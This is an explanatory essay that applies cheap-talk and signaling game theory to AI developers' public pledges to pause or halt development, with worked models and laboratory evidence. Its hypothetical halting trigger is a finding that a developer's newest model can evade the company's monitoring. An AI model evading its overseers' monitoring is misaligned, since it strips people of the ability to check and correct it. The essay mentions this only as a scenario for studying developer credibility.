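# Cheap talk and signaling models of organizations announcing their own future actions

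## Announcements of one's own future action as a game

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one, and cannot be checked by the listener when it is sent. Economists use the idea to study when such messages carry information between parties whose interests differ somewhat. Much of what organizations tell the public about their plans is cheap talk or close to it. For example, a central bank may describe the interest rates it expects to set next year, or a company may promise to close its dirtiest plant by 2035. These announcements do not by themselves make the organization follow through.

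AI developers make such announcements about stopping their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI can be built safely but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is softer, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases its specific commitments do not cover. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the rival developer OpenAI, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that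 developers comply, or what would happen to those that did not.

Statements like these are easy to make, and the speaker later decides whether they come true. In Amodei's case the speaker also decides whether the condition is met, because the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. The speaker can also change the promise. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that its own board can amend. So it is not obvious that an outsider learns anything when a developer says it would probably halt if its models became too dangerous.

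In *Cheap Talk*, the standard introduction to the subject, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that cheap talk is sometimes credible but does not reliably lead people to a good outcome. They think the claim that cheap talk is never credible rests on a confusion about the word "cheap". A message is cheap because it does not directly change what anybody gets, but people respond to messages, and their responses do change what everybody gets. A listener with false beliefs makes mistakes, and some of those mistakes hurt the speaker, so even a ruthless liar will sometimes prefer to tell the truth. Whether that holds in a given case depends on who wants what, so it helps to write the situation down as a game.

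### The order of moves

In a hypothetical example, a developer tells a regulator that it would probably halt if a certain trigger occurred. The trigger is a finding that its newest model can evade the company's monitoring, and a halt means stopping all training of its most capable models for six months. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Type.** The developer is either earnest or an opportunist, and only the developer knows which. If the trigger occurs, an earnest developer halts with a probability of 70%, an opportunist with a probability of 10%. The regulator starts out thinking the two equally likely.
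2. **Message.** The developer, as sender, announces "we would probably halt", or it says something else, or nothing.
3. **Response.** The regulator, as receiver, either relies on the developer to halt of its own accord or imposes a binding rule straight away.
4. **Action.** If the trigger occurs and no rule is in force, the developer looks at what a halt would cost at that moment and either halts or carries on. Its earlier words do not constrain it.
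5. **Payoffs.** The regulator gets 1 if it relied on the developer and the developer halts, −1 if it relied and the developer carries on, and 0 if it imposed the rule, which works but is a burden to run. A developer of either type gets 1 if the regulator relies on it and 0 if the regulator imposes the rule.

The message is cheap talk because it does not directly affect the payoffs, which is the same test Crawford (1998) uses in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. With these payoffs, the regulator should rely on the developer only if it puts the chance of a halt above 50%. Before it hears anything, it puts that chance at 40%, the average of 70% and 10%, so it imposes the rule.

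A developer's "type" covers anything it privately knows about itself that affects what it will do later, such as how much cash it has, how its board would vote, and how worried its leaders are. The term is not a judgment of character, and even an opportunist may simply have investors who would not tolerate six idle months.

Real announcements fit the scheme less neatly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay and said it could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Investors were among the receivers, and they responded within hours: the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. What they were responding to is unclear, because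 the same post reported large transfers of staff to safety work and proposed new legislation. The announced action is also unclear. Nolan reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model, while Johnson describes a delay to public release and limits on employees' use. Both differ from a general slowdown, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for in September, specifying that pacing "does not mean halting model training". An outsider estimating the probability of a halt therefore first has to define what counts as one.

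### Why babbling is always possible

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party would do better by switching while the others keep to theirs. When one side has private information, the receiver's beliefs after hearing a message must also be consistent with how the different types use that message.

In one equilibrium, the regulator ignores whatever the developer says. The developer then gains nothing by choosing one message over another, so it may as well choose without regard to its type. Because the message is then unrelated to the developer's type, the regulator is right to ignore it. The regulator's belief stays at 40%, and it imposes the rule. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap talk game has one, because the argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

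Suppose that earnest developers announced "we would probably halt", that opportunists admitted they probably would not, and that the regulator believed them. For this to be a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different messages, neither type could gain by switching messages. But the opportunist gets 0 for its candour and would get 1 for copying the earnest developer's words, so it copies them. Both types then send the same message, which is called pooling, and the regulator's estimate returns to 40%.

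The problem comes from the payoffs, though, not from the talk being cheap. Farrell and Rabin show this with a firm, Rayco, that is hiring a worker, Sally. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Each cell of the table lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
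| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Here Sally tells Rayco the truth. If her ability is low, the demanding job would make her miserable, so she has no reason to lie to get it. Rayco believes her and earns 2 on average. If it ignored her, it would give her the undemanding job regardless and earn 1.5. If a low-ability Sally instead got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors her work closely, she would claim high ability whether or not it was true. Her words would still have no direct effect on payoffs, but Rayco could learn nothing from them.

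Babbling is also an equilibrium in the first version, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd there because it would require Rayco to treat a plain English sentence as noise when Sally has no motive to deceive. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The regulator can ask the same question about the developer's announcement, but in the halting game the answer doesn't help, because the developer would want the regulator to believe it will halt whether or not it means to.

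Farrell and Rabin also reject the idea that people always reveal as much as their incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task and she gets 2. If she doesn't, Rayco hires her as a manager who will choose the task, and she gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals everything, but only if Rayco interprets anything she says, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. In practice she would decline to answer, and Rayco would understand that she was declining. A developer can likewise decline to answer when a journalist asks for its odds of halting.

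### Plans differ from facts

Sally's ability is settled before she opens her mouth. A halt is not settled when the developer announces it, and this gives the announcement a second way to matter. As with Sally, it may reveal the speaker's type, and the type drives the later action. But it may also change what other people do, and what they do may change whether the speaker goes through with it. Both routes appear in the sum that an outsider has to do:

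*chance of a halt = (chance that the developer is earnest, given the message) × (chance that an earnest developer halts, given how others respond) + the same product for the opportunist.*

An announcement can change the probability of the action it describes even if it reveals nothing about the speaker's type, because rivals may react to it. Suppose the outsider still considers the two types equally likely after hearing the message, and the opportunist's chance of halting stays at 10%. If rivals slow down too, the earnest developer loses less by halting, so its chance of halting rises to 80% and the overall chance of a halt is 45%. If rivals speed up to take advantage, the earnest developer's chance falls to 50% and the overall chance is 30%.

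A written policy can make the announced action depend on how rivals respond. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival that hears the promise and speeds up can release Anthropic from it.

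Farrell and Rabin therefore add a question for the listener when the speaker announces a plan. With a fact, the listener asks whether the speaker would want to be believed if the claim were true, and whether it would also want to be believed if the claim were false. With a plan, the listener also asks whether the speaker would have a reason to carry it out if it thought others believed it. This question doesn't apply to Sally's ability, which doesn't depend on what Rayco thinks. Researchers who test these theories in the laboratory also treat the two subjects separately. Blume, Lai and Lim's survey of experiments on private information, for example, leaves out the communication of intentions.

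### How far a message should move beliefs

Complete separation and complete pooling are the extremes, and real announcements mostly fall somewhere between them. To measure where, it is easiest to work in odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.*

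The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the message is from one type than from the other. Suppose 90% of earnest developers would announce "we would probably halt", and 60% of opportunists would too. The other opportunists keep quiet, perhaps because they dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so the regulator now puts the chance that the developer is earnest at 60%. If rivals do not react, the chance of a halt rises from 40% to 46%.

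The announcement is informative, but the regulator still imposes the rule. To raise its estimate that the developer is earnest above 50%, it would need a message more than twice as likely to come from an earnest developer as from an opportunist (a likelihood ratio above 2). Silence would be more informative. Only 10% of earnest developers keep quiet, against 40% of opportunists, so the odds that a silent developer is earnest are 1 to 4, or 20%. Once most developers make a certain announcement, another developer making it should change an outsider's estimate very little, while a refusal to make it should change the estimate a good deal.

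If opportunists and earnest developers are equally likely to make an announcement (pooling), the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's beliefs don't change. If only earnest developers make it (full separation), the ratio is infinite and the announcement reveals the speaker's type. Five things can move the ratio away from 1 and make an announcement of a future action informative. First, the speaker and listener may want partly the same outcome, in which case, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982, vague statements can be believable where precise ones are not. Second, the plan may be self-enforcing, because once others believe it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. Third, the announcement, or an act that accompanies it, may hurt an opportunist more than an earnest developer. Fourth, the speaker may keep its word now so that others will listen to it later. Fifth, there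 may be several audiences, so that a claim that reassures a regulator alarms an investor, which gives an opportunist a reason not to make it.

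## How much a speaker with a known bias can reveal

In the halting game, both types of developer wanted the regulator's trust whether or not they deserved it, so neither could say anything useful. A more moderate developer might want outsiders to trust it only a little more than they should. If outsiders plan around a halt that never comes, they will be angry, and the developer may end up worse off than if they had expected less. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can credibly reveal roughly where it stands but not exactly, and that the larger its bias, the rougher the information.

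To apply their model, replace the two types with a scale. Let *t* be the developer's private probability of halting if the trigger occurs. Outsiders don't know *t* and start out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After hearing the announcement they choose a level of trust, *a*, also between 0 and 1, which might be the share of their contingency plans that assume a halt. The payoffs are:

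*outsiders: −(a − t)²*

*developer: −(a − t − b)²*

Outsiders lose the square of their error, so they do best by setting trust equal to their average estimate of *t*. The developer wants trust to exceed *t* by *b*, its bias, which outsiders know. Multiplying out the developer's payoff and dropping the terms that trust doesn't affect leaves 2*ba* − (*a* − *t*)². Kevin Smith, in lecture notes for the Stanford course *Disclosure and Financial Markets*, interprets the first term as a constant preference for a higher number and the second as a dislike of inaccuracy. The bias measures the strength of that preference relative to the dislike of inaccuracy.

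### Why exact odds unravel

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and outsiders take stated probabilities at face value. A developer with a 50% chance of halting wants outsiders to believe the chance is 55%, so it says 55%. Outsiders work this out and start subtracting five points from whatever they hear, so the developer now has to say 60%. The same problem arises with any other correction, because the developer picks the statement that outsiders will translate to five points more than the truth. Full separation is therefore impossible for any bias above zero.

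A speaker with a known bias can be honest when small exaggerations are unavailable. Suppose outsiders respond to announcements with only two levels of trust, 30% and 73%. A developer whose true odds are 40% would like a trust level of 45%. It admits to being in the lower group because 30% is 15 points below what it wants, while claiming to be in the higher group would bring 73%, which is 28 points above.

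Neighbouring levels of trust must be at least 2*b* apart, so only finitely many fit between 0 and 1. For each neighbouring pair, some developer is indifferent between the two levels. Its favourite level is exactly halfway between them, so its true odds are *b* below the halfway point. Every developer that accepts the lower level has true odds no higher than that. The lower level is the average of those developers' odds, so it is also at least *b* below the halfway point, which makes the full gap at least 2*b*. With a bias of 0.05, the levels must be at least ten percentage points apart.

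### Where the boundaries fall

Developers therefore sort themselves into intervals. Those in the same interval say the same thing, or things outsiders treat as the same, and outsiders set trust at the middle of the interval. If a boundary at *x* has an interval of length *L* below it and one of length *M* above it, the lower message brings trust of *x* − *L*/2 and the higher message brings trust of *x* + *M*/2.

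A developer exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred the higher one, developers just below it would prefer the higher one too, and the boundary would move down. Its favourite level of trust is *x* + *b*, so the two levels on offer must be equally far from that:

*b + L/2 = M/2 − b, and so M = L + 4b.*

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has length *L* and there are *N* of them, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest *N* for which

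*2N(N − 1)b < 1.*

Two intervals are possible only if the bias *b* is below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, a single interval covers the whole scale, and the developer conveys no information.

For a bias of 0.05, three intervals fit because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is less than 1. Four do not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The three intervals have lengths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A developer with odds below 13% gets trust of 7%, one between 13% and 47% gets 30%, and one above 47% gets 73%.

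Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a wide class of payoffs and prior beliefs. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands. Economists have applied the model to credit ratings, stock reports and, in Jeremy Stein's work, Federal Reserve announcements.

### What "90 percent" means

With a bias of 0.05, a developer that announces a 90% chance of halting tells outsiders only that the chance is above 47%. Whether the true chance is 48% or 99%, the developer wants to be in the highest group, so outsiders should set their trust at 73%.

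Even if every developer in the top group stated its true odds, outsiders would still have to respond with 73% each time. If they trusted "90 percent" more than "60 percent", the developers at 60% would start claiming higher odds.

Blume and colleagues discuss wording in their survey. A developer in the top group could say "our odds are somewhere above 47%", but that is stilted, and a developer certain to halt would more naturally say that it will halt. If the others in the group said the same, nearly all of their statements would be false, but outsiders who knew the pattern would still estimate the group's average odds correctly.

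Low stated odds are more precise. The lowest group spans 13 percentage points and the highest spans 53, so a developer that says a halt is unlikely reveals its odds about four times as precisely as one that says a halt is likely. This is because developers want to seem more likely to halt than they are. A developer at 10% would like to be taken for 15%, but claiming to be in the next group up would get it taken for 30%, so it admits to being in the bottom group. Groups must be wider higher up the scale so that developers below each boundary don't gain by claiming to be above it.

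Residual variance, the average squared error that remains after the announcement, shows how much outsiders have learned. It falls from 0.083 with no talk to 0.016 with three groups, so even this vague message removes about four-fifths of it. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

| Bias | Number of groups | What the highest claim means | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
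| 0.01 | 7 | odds above 74% | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | odds above 47% | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | odds above 30% | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | odds above 10% | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nothing | 0.083 |

A bias of 0.20 is not absurdly large, but at that level outsiders can learn from a developer's most confident promise only that a halt is not extremely unlikely.

The developer gains nothing on average from wanting extra trust, because outsiders correct for the bias. Their trust averages 50% across all developers, the same as the true odds. Vague reports also hurt the developer. Its average loss is 0.018 with three groups, compared with 0.086 if nobody communicates, and would fall to 0.0025 if it could bind itself to report exactly. A moderately biased developer would therefore welcome a way to make its numbers believable.

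### Which equilibrium to expect

Besides the three-group equilibrium, a bias of 0.05 allows a two-group equilibrium, with the boundary at 40%, and babbling, which is an equilibrium whatever the bias. Crawford and Sobel favour the equilibrium with the most groups because both sides prefer it before the developer learns its own odds.

A stricter test casts doubt on that choice. Joseph Farrell proposed that listeners should believe an unexpected claim if the types it describes, and no others, would want them to believe it. Suppose outsiders expect the three groups, but a developer instead claims that its odds are above 76%. If outsiders believed this, they would set trust at 88%. Developers above 76% would prefer that to the 73% they now get, and those below 76% would not, so the claim passes the test. But once outsiders accept it, they infer that any developer still using the old top message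 is between 47% and 76%, and trust in that message drops to 61%. A developer at 70% would then rather make the bolder claim, so the claim is no longer true of everyone who makes it.

Blume and colleagues report that in this class of games Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists. A rival test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, based on whether the lowest type would rather identify itself, generally selects the most informative equilibrium. Nothing guarantees that the two sides will settle on the three groups, so these are best read as an upper limit on what outsiders can learn from rational, self-interested developers.

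### What the example assumes

Outsiders need to know the bias. Suppose they believe it is 0.05 and respond to the three messages with trust of 7%, 30% or 73%, but the actual bias is 0.20. No developer would then choose the lowest message, and every developer whose true odds are above 32% would claim to be in the top group. That group's true odds would average 66% instead of 73%. Across all developers, trust would average about 60%, while the true odds average 50%. A company can therefore gain from exaggerating when outsiders underestimate its bias, which it could not do if they knew the bias.

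The model also treats the developer's odds as fixed before it speaks. That is doubtful for a plan, because regulators and rivals may react to the announcement in ways that change the odds. The boundaries calculated above would then be wrong.

The regulator here can also choose any level of trust, whereas in the earlier game it had a yes-or-no decision. Smith works through a version with only two possible actions. Suppose the regulator will rely on the developer if it puts the odds above 50%, and the bias is still 0.05. Developers above 45% say "rely on us" and those below say "don't". The first group's odds average 72.5%, so the regulator follows the advice. It ends up relying on 55% of developers, when it would choose only 50% if it knew their odds. Communication remains possible with larger biases in this version, up to 0.5, because a developer with low odds cannot gain a little extra trust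 without moving the regulator all the way from no to yes. But the developer now benefits from its bias, because the regulator cannot correct for it by relying on the developer slightly less.

### When the developer always wants more trust

All this depends on the developer's dislike of being overestimated. That dislike may be weak if the developer thinks the trigger will probably never occur, or that the public will have forgotten by then. At the extreme, the developer wants as much trust as it can get, whatever its true odds of following through.

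On a single scale, such a developer can't influence trust. As in the two-type game, every developer would send whichever message brought the most trust, so trust stays at outsiders' initial 50%.

A little information can still get through. Smith gives an example in which senders say "tea" if their type is near either end of the scale and "coffee" if it is near the middle. In the halting case, "tea" might mean that the odds are below 25% or above 75%. The average is 50% after either word, so developers have no reason to prefer one over the other. An outsider who cares only about the average learns nothing useful, but one who has to insure against surprises might find the message useful.

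A speaker with a known bias can reveal more when there is a second quantity to compare with the first. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that a speaker whose aims don't depend on the facts can always make credible comparisons between several things. Suppose a developer privately knows how likely it is to halt in response to each of two triggers, evidence that a model evades monitoring and evidence that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Outsiders consider the two probabilities independent and every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the developer announces that it is more likely to halt in response to the weapon evidence, outsiders raise their estimate for that trigger from 50% to 67% and lower their estimate for the other from 50% to 33%.

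If the developer cares only about the sum of the two, it has no reason to lie, since the opposite ranking would bring the same total. The ranking reveals something about the developer's priorities and reduces the residual variance for each trigger from 0.083 to 0.056. But it doesn't show whether the developer is likely to halt over either trigger, because a developer with a 5% and a 3% chance of halting can make the same announcement as one with a 95% and a 90% chance.

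Whether the developer benefits from the comparison depends on how it values the two kinds of trust. If one strong reputation is enough, 67% and 33% are better for it than 50% and 50%, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh would call the talk persuasive. If its weaker reputation holds it back, the comparison hurts it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also find that information which helps a single decision maker can hurt when several decision makers react to one another.

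Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that such a speaker can also gain credibility by making its self-serving messages less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can keep the status quo or pass one of two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which is. The think tank's payoff is 0 from the status quo, 1 from reform 1 and 2 from reform 2, regardless of which reform is good. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure it is the good one.

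If the lawmaker believed everything the think tank said, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad, and otherwise recommends reform 1. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right exactly 75% of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent about passing it, and the lawmaker passes it half the time. The think tank expects 1 from recommending reform 2 (half of 2) and gets 1 for certain from recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to change what it does. It earns 1 on average, compared with 0 if it says nothing.

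The halting problem has this structure if outsiders have more than one alternative to a binding rule. Suppose a developer would prefer to police itself, would accept an outside auditor with the power to stop training as its second choice, and would like a binding rule least. Outsiders can fully believe the developer when it says an auditor is needed. When it says it can police itself, its statements must be unreliable enough that outsiders accept them only some of the time, because if they always did, the developer would always say this.

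The think tank would do even better if it could commit in advance to a reporting rule. The lawmaker could then pass reform 2 every time the think tank recommended it, and the think tank would earn 1.67 on average. Lipnowski and Ravid show that with finitely many possibilities, a speaker of this kind almost always either gets its best outcome from cheap talk or would gain from the ability to commit.

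### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the Crawford and Sobel game many times, because an experimenter can set the bias exactly. Cai and Wang ran one of the clearest tests, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and reported it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006). In each round, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number above it by a set amount, the bias. Both players knew the bias, and no two people played together more than once.

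The table shows the correlation of messages and choices with the secret number, where 1 means they followed it perfectly and 0 means not at all. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Messages: predicted | Messages: actual | Choices: predicted | Choices: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
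| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The results supported Crawford and Sobel's main prediction that senders convey less information as their bias grows. But senders with a sizeable bias revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers still responded to messages when the bias was 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling.

The rounds with a bias of 4 resemble a situation in which most companies make the boldest promise available. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the secret number in those rounds averaged about 6. When they said "5", it averaged 3.25. Senders rarely said "1", but when they did, the number was 1 in 61% of cases.

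Receivers trusted the messages too much and averaged 66 points a round, against the 72 that equilibrium predicts, while senders averaged 37 instead of 29. Cai and Wang calculated how different rules would have done against the messages people actually sent. Believing every message would have earned a receiver 58 points, and ignoring every message and choosing 5 would have earned 72. The best rule, which would have earned 77, was to treat "9" as 6, "7" as 4 and "5" as 3. So the messages were useful only to a receiver who discounted them heavily.

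Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how many steps ahead people think. They could classify how 24 of the 32 people in their longest session behaved as senders. Two told the truth, eight added the bias to the truth, ten said "9" whatever the number was, and four came close to the highest-scoring strategy. As receivers, three people consistently believed what they heard. A few naive people on each side are enough for some information to get through. A sender who always told the truth would have averaged 23 points, against 50 for the best strategy.

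The pattern didn't fade over 31 rounds. It also persisted when the experimenters gave senders an imperfect signal of the secret number, which counts against the idea that receivers were deferring to an expert. But practice may matter more than those 31 rounds suggest. Cai and Wang note that in an earlier experiment with 60 rounds and more feedback about other players, senders grew more guarded and receivers less gullible.

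Blume and colleagues found the same excess honesty and trust in all the experiments they surveyed except one, in which people traded the information in a market. In an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers could describe the quality of an asset before buyers bid for it. The conflict of interest was so large that in theory the sellers' claims should have had no effect, but buyers often believed inflated claims and paid more than the asset was worth. Other researchers found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could mean guilt or just mental effort. If lying is itself a burden to the sender, the messages aren't strictly cheap talk.

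*Cheap Talk Games*, a more recent replication with Taiwanese subjects, checked whether the result depends on the artificial setting. It again found more communication than the theory predicts, though behaviour was closer to equilibrium when the experimenters cut the number of possible secret numbers from five to three. People may follow the theory more closely when the game is easier to think through. These results should therefore be applied with caution to a company whose lawyers and communications staff review each sentence, since students playing for about $20 are probably more candid.

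Companies also make announcements in prose, whereas most experiments allow only numbers. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compared the two with 74 subjects in Pittsburgh. The secret number ran from −100 to 100, and the bias was 40 or 80, equivalent to 0.20 and 0.40 on the halting scale. Free text moved people further from equilibrium, although Minozzi and Woon had expected the opposite because it is easier to be vague in words. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. With the larger bias, where babbling is the only equilibrium, senders earned about $1.16 more per round with text than with numbers, while receivers' earnings hardly changed.

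## Why policymakers announce ranges instead of plans

For years, critics attacked the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) for making vague statements. Stein (1989) argued in *Cheap Talk and the Fed* that the Fed can credibly give a range for its goals but can't credibly state them precisely. This explanation doesn't depend on the Fed being timid or secretive. The paper was the first well-known use of Crawford and Sobel's model for an institution talking about its own future policy.

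### What the Fed gains from a small lie

Conlon (1994) sets out the model in *Can the government talk cheap?* before criticizing it. The model has two periods. The Fed has a target for the exchange rate, *T*, which is the same in both periods and known only to the Fed. It also wants interest rates to stay at a normal level, which everybody knows. Its one tool is the money supply in the second period. More money moves the exchange rate towards the target but pushes interest rates away from normal, so the Fed compromises and supplies *T*/2.

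Today's exchange rate depends on how much money traders expect the Fed to supply tomorrow. If the Fed's target is *T*, the rate will be on target when traders expect a supply of *T*, but the Fed plans to supply only half of *T*. Traders know the Fed supplies half its target, so it wants them to believe the target is 2*T*, which would lead them to expect *T*.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce now but no longer the best one to carry out once others have relied on it. The Fed benefits today if markets expect plentiful money, but after markets have acted on that expectation, supplying the money would only disturb interest rates. A developer that announces a future halt is in a similar position, because it gains trust now and the halt would hurt it only later.

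Suppose the Fed's target is 4. It plans a money supply of 2 but wants markets to expect 4. If markets believed its announcements, it would claim a target of 8 so that they would expect 4. Markets would learn to halve whatever target they heard, the Fed would have to claim 16, and no stated number would stay believable.

Now suppose the Fed can only call its target small (0 to 1), moderate (1 to 6) or large (6 to 35). Markets that hear "moderate" assume 3.5, the middle of the range, and markets that hear "large" assume 20.5. A Fed with a target of 4 still wants them to believe 8, but if it deceives them, Stein writes, it "has to tell big lies, rather than small ones". Saying "moderate" leaves their estimate 4.5 below 8, while saying "large" would put it 12.5 above, so the Fed tells the truth.

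As before, each boundary falls where the speaker is indifferent between the two neighboring ranges. A Fed with a target of exactly 6 wants markets to believe 12, which is halfway between 3.5 and 20.5. The ranges widen quickly because the Fed wants to exaggerate more when its target is higher, whereas the developer in the previous section always wanted the same few extra points of trust.

### A regulator with three words

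*Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) has a simpler example from bank supervision. A regulator has a preferred level of risk for a bank's loans, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bank doesn't know what it is. The bank wants a level 1/24 higher than the regulator's. It doesn't want to go much further, because an unhappy regulator can examine it more often or block its mergers.

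If the regulator prefers 0.58 and says so, the bank takes 0.62. The regulator would do better to say 0.54, so exact numbers unravel here as they did for the Fed. With three words, however, the regulator has no reason to lie:

| Announcement | Regulator's preferred risk | Bank's best guess | Risk the bank takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Medium | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
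| High | 0.83 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A regulator that prefers 0.58 gets 0.71 if it says "medium", which is 0.13 more than it wants. If it says "low", it gets 0.29, which is 0.29 less than it wants.

The regulator's "low" covers half the scale, while its "high" covers only a sixth. Its low claims are vaguer because it is tempted to understate, which is the reverse of the developer's case. In both cases, outsiders learn most from a statement that goes against the speaker's temptation.

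Members of Congress wanted the Fed to videotape its policy meetings. Haubrich expected the tapes to be vague, because cameras don't change what speakers want listeners to believe. For the same reason, a journalist who presses a developer to replace "probably" with a percentage may get a number that is no more informative.

### Expectations have to jump

Conlon objects that Stein never explains what keeps the Fed to its short list of ranges. Haubrich uses the bank regulator to show the problem. Suppose the regulator prefers 0.67. If it says "medium", the bank takes 0.71. But if it says its preference lies "between 0.42 and 0.83", a bank that took this literally would guess 0.625, add its usual 0.04 and take 0.67, as the regulator wants. Other regulators would skew their ranges too, the bank would learn to correct for it, and the ranges would lose their credibility just as the exact numbers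 did.

The three words work only if the bank doesn't adjust its estimate slightly when the wording changes slightly. It might treat "0.42 to 0.83" as another way of saying "medium", or it might decide that something has gone badly wrong and cut its risk sharply. Either way, at some point between the wording for "medium" and the wording for "low", a tiny change in the announcement must cause a large change in what the bank does. Conlon finds such jumps implausible.

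They are even less plausible with a large audience. If banks differ in how much risk they want, they will react differently to an unexpected announcement. Their average reaction may then be smooth even if each bank's reaction jumps, and the regulator can fine-tune the average. Financial markets are an audience of this kind.

The objection has less force when listeners have only a few possible responses, because the speaker then can't shift their response slightly. Conlon accepts that cheap talk can work in such cases. The objection therefore applies less to a regulator deciding whether to impose a binding rule on a developer than to outsiders who can trust the developer a little more or a little less. Stein's argument also holds if custom limits the speaker to a few standard phrases, as when a committee can only say it leans towards raising, holding or cutting interest rates. Haubrich concludes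 that cheap talk is an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for vagueness.

### When an honest forecast is not enough

In Stein's model, the Fed would get the best possible outcome if somebody could force it to state its target truthfully. *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) deals with a harder case, in which the central bank is also tempted to break its promises.

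Suppose the bank wants inflation of 2% and output one point above its normal level. Its loss is the squared miss on inflation plus four times the squared miss on output. Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages. If people expect 2%, the bank does best by creating 2.8%. People who understand this ask for higher wages in advance, and expectations keep rising until they reach 6%, where a further surprise would hurt the bank more than it helped. Output is then back at its normal level, and the bank has gained nothing from the extra inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of trap in 1977.

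Now suppose the bank also has a private forecast of an economic shock. Even if the bank revealed it honestly, people would still expect the bank to add extra inflation. Congress could order the bank to respond only to its forecast, but the bank could then misreport the forecast to justify the extra inflation. The public couldn't detect this from the results, because those also depend on shocks that nobody foresaw.

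The bank can make a credible announcement if a rule fixes the growth of the money supply regardless of its forecast. Suppose its inflation forecast under this rule could be anything from −1% to 5%. The bank would like people to expect one percentage point less inflation than it forecasts, because surprise inflation would still raise output. It can't credibly announce the forecast itself, but it can credibly say whether the forecast is above or below 4%. If it forecasts 4.5%, it would like people to expect 3.5%. Saying "above 4%" makes them expect 4.5%, which is closer to what the bank wants than the 1.5% they would expect if it said "below 4%".

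The rule also stops the bank from offsetting shocks it sees coming. The table shows the bank's average loss under three arrangements, excluding shocks nobody can foresee.

| Size of the shocks the bank can foresee | Free hand | Fixed rule, no announcement | Fixed rule, vague announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 points either way | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Up to 5 points either way | 5.0 | 11.4 | 6.2 |

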